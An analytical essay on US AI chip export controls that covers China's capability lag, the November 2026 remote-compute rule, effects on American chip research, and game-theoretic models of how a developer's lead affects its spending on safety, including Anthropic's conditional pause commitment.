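V5 would be a much harder test. According to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), industry sources told a Chinese newspaper in early November that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips, which it had until then used mostly to run finished models. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes this as a plan for 2027, while the Journal's sources say that training on Huawei chips is already under way. Both could be true if DeepSeek has started on older chips and will switch to the 950 later, but neither company has confirmed this.

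A shortage of Chinese chips may delay DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on them. An analyst told The Straits Times that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. DeepSeek's engineers also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which takes time away from research. If V5 succeeds, it will show that Chinese chips can train a leading model. Judging whether scarcity helped would also require knowing how long the training took and how V5 compared with American models from the same month.

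### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of earlier American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, while OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 146.8. The margins of error of those two scores overlap, so the gap in months is approximate.

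Measurements from 2026 mostly fall in the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Most recently, in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch report that placed Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

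The gap between Chinese and American models looks small on some tests but much larger on harder tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. Its analyst Robert Lea thinks this raises questions about the usefulness of the controls, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a small difference in score can still represent months of work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that users preferred the Chinese model Kimi K3 to every other model for designing web pages, but that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models solve close to 90%. In a joint British and American test of hacking ability, the leading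 American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Why the gap cannot show what the controls did

Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show what the gap was before them. Even if it did, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because Chinese developers have had several ways to ease the shortage.

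- **Remote access.** Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in data centres abroad, typically on Nvidia chips that they couldn't import, as TechSpot reported.
- **Stockpiles.** Tencent was the first company to order H800s. After Washington banned them, its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Nearly two years later he still said that its supply was adequate for training, as CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate* reports.
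- **Diverted chips.** Chinese companies have built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Industry insiders told the Journal that these still fall far short of what the companies need for training.
- **Distillation.** Several leading Chinese laboratories deny distilling American models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Anthropic's Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, but nowhere near all of it. Chan also thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise.

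The first three mean that China was less short of chips than the rules intended, so the measured gap understates what strict controls would do. Distillation would narrow the gap even if no controlled chips reached Chinese developers. Chinese companies' smaller budgets widen the gap regardless of the controls. A seven-month lag could be the remainder of a much larger one created by the controls, or roughly what the difference in budgets would have produced by itself.

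### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The November rule removes much of the remote access that has eased the shortage. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimated in The Straits Times that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress' figure is 24%.

Lau said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent's next model would probably take longer to develop. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that he and a colleague expected little effect on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent had also been due to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, but Oracle withdrew that month, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*.

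Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned the next day that the company might scale back its plans for new data centres, which had targeted more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

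These reactions are mostly forecasts and announcements from the first two weeks. Tencent had just missed analysts' revenue expectations, which may have given it a reason to blame delays on Washington. But the reactions do agree that training will suffer more than running finished models, which makes sense because Nvidia's chips are much better for large training runs.

Projections that the Institute for Progress made before the rule allow a rough estimate of the loss. According to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, the institute expected China's remote compute to grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, or about a third of the total. Together with the 24% share for 2026, these figures imply the following totals.

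| H100 equivalents | Remote | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 1.0 million | 3.2 million | 4.2 million |
| End of 2027, as projected | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 8.4 million |
| End of 2027, if all remote access ends | 0 | 5.6 million | 5.6 million |

China's compute would still grow by about a third in 2027, but without the rule it would have doubled. It would fall at first, because existing rentals above the limit need a licence by mid-February, while new domestic chips arrive throughout the year. At an even pace, those chips would take about five months to replace the lost compute. These estimates assume that the other sources grow as the institute expected, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200.

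The loss could also be smaller if Chinese companies find other ways to rent computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage them to turn to data centres in the United States, which the new rule does not seem to cover. The Journal's sources say companies are already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, but that they expect this to be risky and doubt they can find clusters large enough to train new models.

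### What each view predicts for 2027

Defenders of the controls should expect the gap to widen in 2027. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of up to nine months, and Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months would apply if Washington also stopped smuggling and distillation. Defenders should also expect fewer large Chinese models and later releases.

Most people who think the controls backfire also expect a slow 2027. Lau thinks the rule will accelerate Chinese chip development only in the longer run. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks it could make domestic companies take chips more seriously but told the Journal that "it is going to take a while". An adviser to the Chinese government called the restrictions a "window period" for the country to grow. On this view, Chinese companies would still move to domestic hardware faster in 2027. DeepSeek would finish pre-training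 V5 on Ascend chips. Alibaba, which is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, would get most of its new AI processors from domestic suppliers, as Fong expects in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*.

People who think the answer depends on timing can accept both forecasts. Only the stronger claim, that better software makes the controls futile, would be wrong if the gap widened at all. Next year's results can therefore be evidence against that claim, but they can't show whether the controls will help China in the 2030s.

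Even if the gap widened, it would be hard to attribute the change to chips. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, a month before the rule, so Chinese developers are losing access to American models and American chips at almost the same time. Comparing Chinese companies could help separate the two effects. Stronger defences should affect every company that distills. Losing rented chips should hurt startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax, which may have to rent from rivals, more than Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, which have invested in their own data centres in China. In late November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. If the startups fall well behind the large companies during 2027, the chip shortage is the more likely cause.

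## What the controls do to AI progress in the United States

Export controls may speed up American AI progress if chips that can't go to China go to American developers instead. They may also slow it if chipmakers lose revenue and do less research on their next chips. The argument about China used to justify the controls can also win votes for subsidies and faster building permits in the United States.

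### Where the unsold chips go

Whether export controls help American developers depends on what limits the supply of chips. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chip designer can get 100 chips a month from its factories, while American buyers want 120 and Chinese buyers want 30. If the designer fills two thirds of each order, the Americans get 80 chips and the Chinese get 20. If Washington then bans sales to China, the Americans get all 100, or 25% more. The designer still sells every chip, though perhaps at a lower price because fewer buyers are bidding.

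Now suppose the factories could make 200 chips a month. Under free trade the designer fills every order and sells 150. After a ban it sells 120, and the factories never make the other 30. American buyers get the same 120 chips as before, but the designer loses a fifth of its sales.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests a shortage. In late 2024, buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group quoted by Cointelegraph. When the US government decided a year later to allow H200 sales to China, TechInsights predicted in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that Chinese orders would compete directly with those of existing customers. The research firm thought Nvidia might be able to raise its prices enough to cover the government's 25% cut.

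An Nvidia spokesperson said that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact" on supply in the United States. But Fintool, an investor site, points out that the H200 needs manufacturing capacity at TSMC that could otherwise go to Nvidia's newer systems.

Nvidia's later behaviour is more consistent with a shortage than its statement was. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report, which it could not verify, that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. If the report is accurate, Nvidia used capacity meant for Chinese customers to make better chips for other customers. American controls were only part of the reason, since Asia Times also blames Beijing's policy of favouring domestic chips.

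Nvidia has hardly needed Chinese customers since then. Its data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

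However, capacity can grow. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear contracts for memory. If Nvidia had also expected Chinese orders, it might have committed to more, and its suppliers might have built more factories. Over several years, some of the chips that China doesn't buy never get made, even if the industry is sold out today. Extra chips also don't help American developers who lack the data centres or electricity to run them.

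The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, would have given American buyers a right of first refusal before a chipmaker could get an export licence. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that the United States can't use, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the act would cover even older chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. American developers have little use for those chips, although the factories that make them might be able to make better ones.

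The White House opposed the act too. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported that Congress would probably leave the act out of the final defence bill. The act is not among the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the next defence bill in December 2026. The idea of putting American customers first partly survived in the H200 rules of January 2026, which, according to Tech Policy Press, capped shipments to China at 50% of sales in the United States.

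Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Priority access to chips would be worth little to a company that could already buy all it wanted, so Microsoft's support is modest evidence that the shortage was real.

### Lost sales and lost research

A chipmaker that loses customers has less money for research and less reason to do it, because a better design earns less when fewer people can buy it. *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by ITIF, the think tank that Castro heads, estimates the loss if American companies stopped selling chips to China entirely.

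The model takes 2024 as its starting point. American companies sold $318 billion worth of chips worldwide that year, including about half of the $151 billion worth that China bought. They would therefore lose about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF assumes that they would go on spending 17.7% of their revenue on R&D:

lost R&D = 17.7% × $77 billion ≈ $14 billion

The industry spent $56.2 billion on R&D in 2024, so the loss would be about 24%.

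The 24% fall in research spending follows from the model's assumptions. China accounted for 24% of American companies' chip sales, and the model treats research as a fixed share of revenue, so losing those sales reduces research by the same percentage. ITIF considers the fixed share cautious, since companies that lose revenue usually also reduce the share they spend on research. But the model also assumes that American companies can't sell the chips to anyone else, which is wrong for AI chips during a shortage.

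Full decoupling would also go far beyond the actual controls, because it would include ordinary chips for phones and electric cars. In a milder scenario, American companies lose a quarter of their Chinese sales and R&D falls by about $3 billion, or 6%. Even the larger loss now looks small beside the growth from the AI boom. ITIF expected the whole American chip industry to earn about $396 billion a year within five years if it kept its Chinese customers. By autumn 2026, Nvidia's revenue alone was running at $463 billion a year, while it sold few AI chips to China.

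The evidence that controls hurt suppliers is better than the evidence that they reduce research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers the US government added to the Entity List or similar lists between 2010 and 2022. Twenty days after the announcement, the suppliers' share prices were on average 2.5% lower than general market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

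The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar exporters. Many also stopped selling to Chinese companies that weren't on the lists, probably because they feared these companies might resell the goods or be listed next. Even after three years, the suppliers had not found enough customers elsewhere to make up for the loss.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worst case, a "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse products and even lower revenue. It also points out that capital spending by the suppliers in the New York Fed paper stayed stable, which doesn't fit that pattern. The New York Fed paper's main results do not include research spending, and they mostly describe the years before the AI boom, when a supplier that lost a Chinese customer had trouble replacing it. Since 2023, Nvidia has instead had more demand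 than it could meet.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading stock index for the chip industry. It uses their calls with investors to identify which of them the controls affected, then compares each company's research in the two years before a control with its research in the two years after.

| Control | Measure | Change at affected companies | Change at other companies |
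|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | R&D spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | R&D spending | +68% | +27% |

Most of the difference after 2022 probably comes from the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. The controls cover the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so they affect the companies that gained most from the boom. If these companies could also have sold those products to China, they might have increased their research by more than 68%. The study also selected companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it could miss a company that had shrunk badly after losing its Chinese sales. Still, research at the leading companies grew quickly under the controls, so the controls can at most have slowed that growth.

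The threat of controls may even have increased revenue at first for makers of chipmaking equipment. Three leading companies' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to a CSIS report summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). The likely reason is stockpiling, which only brings later sales forward, so the companies may still lose revenue in the end.

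### A tax on the companies Washington relies on

*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that export controls now work like a tax on the companies that keep the United States ahead. During the Cold War, the federal government could block such companies' sales to the Soviet Union because it was their biggest backer. It provided 65% of American R&D spending in 1960. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years that companies produced them.

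By 2024 the federal share of R&D funding had fallen to 19%, while businesses provided 75%. Federal purchases make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Microsoft, but Chinese orders accounted for more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

These companies therefore have good reasons to lobby against controls, and Washington keeps switching between strict rules and loose ones. China stockpiles equipment and rents advanced chips while the rules are loose, and American companies lose sales when the rules are strict. Anthropic lost sales worldwide when the government briefly restricted its latest models in June 2026. The law professors Bloomfield and Gordon think this switching could combine the drawbacks of both policies, because China still gets the technology and American companies can't plan their research around stable rules.

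Economists have found that the most productive companies invest more in invention when their market grows, and Bloomfield and Gordon infer that these companies will invest less when controls shrink it. One objection is that chip factories are already sold out, so Chinese demand only raises prices, and losing it costs shareholders money without reducing output or research. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that output may not change in the short run, but companies plan factories and research years ahead for the market they expect to have.

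That is a reasonable inference for a company that expects to be shut out of China for years and has few other customers. It is less convincing for Nvidia, whose sales doubled in a year with little of the growth coming from China. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, twice the annual loss of research spending that ITIF predicts for the whole American industry. It doesn't lack money for research, so controls could reduce its research only by making the results less valuable.

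Bloomfield and Gordon propose stricter controls combined with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. Suppose a company expects a research project to cost $100 million and earn $110 million, including $20 million in China. If a ban eliminates the Chinese earnings, the company will expect only $90 million and drop the project. A 15% tax credit would reduce the cost to $85 million and make the project profitable again. The company would also have less reason to lobby against the ban, so the two professors think credits would make controls more stable.

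But if the project were expected to earn $300 million, the company would go ahead with or without China, and the credit would be a gift. Bloomfield and Gordon admit that the proposal could look like a handout to the world's richest companies. They reply that the government has designed R&D subsidies that raise research spending instead of profits. This would probably be harder at Nvidia, where many projects are presumably profitable enough to go ahead anyway, than at companies that depend more on China.

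The credits would also speed up American chip development. Bloomfield and Gordon want this, but it is a drawback for anyone who supports controls to gain time for alignment research. More stable controls might outweigh that drawback if they slowed China enough for American developers to feel able to slow down too.

### Subsidies and faster permits

Worry about China leads the United States to support its own industry as well as restrict exports. PYMNTS describes American chip policy over much of the past decade as combining tighter export controls with heavy investment in domestic chipmaking through the CHIPS and Science Act. The act authorised $280 billion in 2022, including about $53 billion for the chip industry. China has subsidised its own chip industry for much longer.

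Losses from the controls can become a reason for more subsidies. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that if Washington keeps using controls, it may also need policies that create domestic demand for the restricted products. They mention the CHIPS Act as a step in this direction but warn that such investments usually take years to add capacity.

Opponents of broad controls often want the same help. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025), an opinion piece, opposes blanket bans on commercial sales but accepts controls on the most dangerous technologies. It argues that the United States will stay ahead by building more, and calls for standardised CHIPS Act permits, a task force to speed them up, quicker visas for scientists and engineers, and larger tax incentives. Lighter regulation of this sort could get new factories running sooner.

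Not all of this is an effect of the controls. Congress passed the CHIPS Act two months before the rules of October 2022, so those rules can't have caused it. Rivalry with China and the pandemic's chip shortages are more likely causes, and both would have existed without export controls. The controls may still make subsidies last longer, since companies that lose sales have a stronger case for compensation. This is an inference from politics, and it would be hard to measure how much money or how many permits depended on the controls.

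### How large the total effect could be

CFR considered a scenario in which China buys three million H200s in 2026. If those chips all went to American buyers instead, they would add at most 10% to the thirty million or more H100 equivalents that Zakaria counted in the United States.

If methods and the supply of compute improve at the rates assumed earlier for China, 10% more compute in the United States brings a given capability forward by 4.8 × log₂ 1.1 months, or about three weeks. The same chips would add about 70% to China's compute, which is roughly 4.2 million H100 equivalents, and bring the capability forward there by almost four months. Most of the controls' effect on the gap between the two countries would therefore come from slowing China.

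The American gain could be larger if, without the controls, China would still be buying the same share of Nvidia's chips as before, when it provided 20% to 25% of the company's revenue. All other buyers together would then have 25% to 33% more compute under the controls than under free trade, and the gain would be one and a half to two months.

All these estimates are probably too high for the controls as they worked until November 2026. Chinese companies still got access to many of the chips through rental and smuggling, and without the controls chipmakers might have expanded production further to serve a larger market. American developers also use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models or run experiments.

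The controls can also slow American AI by reducing chip research, though this effect takes longer to appear. TechInsights put Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips at $40 billion to $50 billion if nothing limited supply, which is about a tenth of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. Suppose the shortage ends, Nvidia and its suppliers then do 10% less research without these customers, and their chips improve 5% more slowly as a result. If the compute a dollar buys would otherwise double every two years, it would be about 8% lower after five years. That would delay American AI by a little under three weeks.

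Only the sales figures in this calculation come from data, and the other numbers are guesses. The two effects also mostly can't happen together while chips are scarce, because when an American developer buys a chip that a Chinese developer would have bought, the seller hasn't lost a sale.

The controls therefore probably speed up American AI progress during the chip shortage by a few weeks, and by about two months at most. Once chips are plentiful, the loss of research could gradually cancel a gain of a few weeks, but cancelling a two-month gain would take much longer. Subsidies could have a larger effect than either, but most of them would probably exist without the controls.

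## How a lead over rivals changes spending on safety

Defenders of the controls assume that a developer far ahead of its rivals will use some of its lead on safety. Two theoretical models of technology races describe when a lead should make developers more careful. One developer, Anthropic, says in its rules how it would use a lead.

### A race won by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

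A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must take fewer precautions than the leader by more than Δ, so its AI would be safe with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as

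*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes precautions only up to Δ/*e*, because beyond that point the runner-up would overtake it. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses *s* = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 50%, as defenders of the controls would hope. But halving the enmity to 0.4 has the same effect, and critics say that the controls increase enmity. If a control widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's precautions (*s*) would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. A wider lead makes the leader more careful only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the enmity. The enmity in this formula is the runner-up's, so the effect of the controls depends partly on how much China fears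 an American victory.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
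| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind spends less on safety. AI developers are probably closest to the last column, since they can see from public benchmarks roughly where their rivals stand.

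The table also gives a rough idea of how much safer the race would be without a Chinese competitor. If controls removed one of five equally matched teams, at enmity 1 and with everyone's capability known, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 61%, and the four remaining teams would still be racing each other.

### When the laggard takes the risk

In this model, the most capable team always wins, so a laggard's willingness to cut corners on safety matters only as a threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, analyses a race that a laggard can win by taking risks.

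In the model, two states try to master a technology that has three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state may move up a level by chance, then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. Deploying everything it knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning but the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that knows more can deploy the same version more safely, and at the third level the risk disappears. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster.

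Whether a laggard deploys early can depend on its enmity toward the leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state one level behind can deploy an early version that has a 20% chance of ending the race, including an 11% chance of disaster. If it waits, it must advance twice before the leader advances once, so it will lose about three quarters of the time. With enmity of 0.5, deploying now reduces its expected loss from the leader winning by 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.075. That is less than the 0.11 it expects to lose from a disaster, so it waits. With enmity of 0.9, the reduction is 0.135, so it deploys. If it had first caught up with the leader, it could have deployed an equally powerful version at a much lower risk.

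A close race can be safer than an unequal one. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner. A runner who is level with the leader can hope to win honestly, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is moderately behind can win only by taking a shortcut. In their model, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, but safer when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor.

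Half-effective export controls could be worse than either strict controls or none. Controls that left Chinese developers a few months behind, with capable models and a strong fear of losing, would tempt them to spend less on safety to catch up. Controls that left them several years behind might make the race safer than free trade would. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model of the race to justify manipulating the gap, because reducing enmity may do more good and, in the model, never increases the risk.

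They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy everything they can if the risk of doing so is below about 17%, and hold back if it is above 20%. Safety research that reduced the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would take a risk they had been avoiding. Larger improvements reduce the total risk. Smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are already taking the risk.

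### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and Stafford and colleagues treat each country as a single actor. In reality, American developers compete with each other as well as with China. The Armstrong model is easy to extend to rivals with different levels of enmity, because each rival limits the leader's precautions to its own Δ/*e*, and the lowest limit applies.

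Suppose that complete precautions would delay the leader by 12 months. A Chinese rival seven months behind with enmity of 1 limits the leader to 7/12, or 0.58, of those precautions. An American rival two months behind with enmity of 0.5 limits it to (2/12)/0.5, or 0.33. The American rival sets the lower limit, so widening the lead over China does not let the leader take more precautions. If the American rival's enmity were only 0.2, its limit would rise to 0.83, and a wider lead over China would allow more precautions. An American laboratory may mind losing to another American company less than losing to a Chinese one, but it would still lose customers and investors.

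Neither model includes a government that sets a minimum level of precautions. Such a rule would apply to all American laboratories, so they could take more precautions without losing ground to each other. Only the lead over China would then limit how strict the rule could be. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the limit is 0.25. If American law required 0.4, a Chinese rival could overtake by taking precautions of just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 75% to about 80%. If the lead were 0.4, the limit would be 0.5 and the same law would do no harm. Making room for a stricter rule is probably the best theoretical argument for the controls, but it works only if the government regulates.

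The models also omit small accidents. In them, any disaster ends the race, but a real accident might be mild enough for everyone to survive and serious enough to make every developer spend more on safety, whatever its lead. Finally, *s* stands for precautions in one project, not spending on alignment research. A developer could delay a release for months of testing without learning anything that makes later AI systems safer.

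### Anthropic's lead condition

Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the promise depend on competitors. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

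The main condition applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

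This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. The condition doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead, so Anthropic decides when the promise applies.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, whether or not it has a lead. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the lead condition and adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is much weaker than promising to pause. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, argues that even the old promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post blames Anthropic for letting people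 think otherwise.

The policy counts any competitor, American or Chinese. If another American laboratory were two months behind, Anthropic could reasonably say that it had no significant lead, even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Chip controls don't directly change the gap between American laboratories. They may leave more chips for American buyers, but all the laboratories can bid for them. A wide lead over China is therefore necessary for this promise to apply, but not enough on its own.

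The controls could matter more for another of Anthropic's commitments. If all competitors that have or will soon have highly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained the risks, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety measures, and to delay its own models until it does. The commitment does not apply if even one developer near the front is careless. If the controls kept Chinese developers well behind, only the American laboratories would have to meet the standard, and American law could require them to. The commitment would then depend on cooperation among a few companies in one country instead of on one company's lead over all the others.

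### What safety costs compared with the lead

Whether a developer needs a long lead also depends on how much time safety measures take. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated what the main American safety bills would cost. The bills mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

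He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already did such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that a large company would need $25 million for similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% or less. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. On these figures, a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times.

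Chip policy could change the ratio far more. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed large exports. The large exports have not happened, because Beijing refused the H200 chip.

His percentages can be converted into time. At the rates of progress assumed earlier to compare American and Chinese compute, a developer that moves a share *f* of its compute from making models more capable to making them safe falls behind by about 4.8 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months.

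| Share of compute moved to safety | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4 days |
| 10% | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months |

Even if Alexander's estimate is five times too low, the safety rules would delay American developers by about three weeks. By the same method, cutting the American compute advantage from 10 times to 1.7 times would bring China about a year closer. So his conclusion that chip policy matters more to the race than these rules doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the delay.

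The table also suggests that American developers don't need a wider lead over China to spend more on safety. With a lead of about seven months, they could move half their compute to safety and still be ahead. If they spend much less than that, as seems likely, something other than China is probably holding them back. Competition at home is a plausible reason, since moving 20% of compute to safety would use up most of a two-month lead over an American rival. These figures are rough because they treat compute as the only limit on progress, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to reverse the comparison.

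Money and compute may be the wrong things to count, however. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that compliance slows a whole organisation. Facebook's legal department has about 2.5% of the company's employees (2,000 of 80,000), but the essay maintains that it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Stricter compliance might also deter the young researchers laboratories want to hire. The essay doesn't measure either effect, and it concedes that most proposed rules don't yet seem to do this kind of damage. It adds that much safety work is ordinary engineering that customers want anyway, such as making models follow instructions and invent fewer facts.

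Delays are a more serious problem for Alexander's estimate, because a mandatory review that costs almost nothing can still hold up a release for months. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Chinese regulators' security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot by roughly six months, nearly as long as the whole gap between American and Chinese models. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. A slow review also sets a developer back less if the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. Rules that limit training itself would set developers back much more than the bills Alexander examined.

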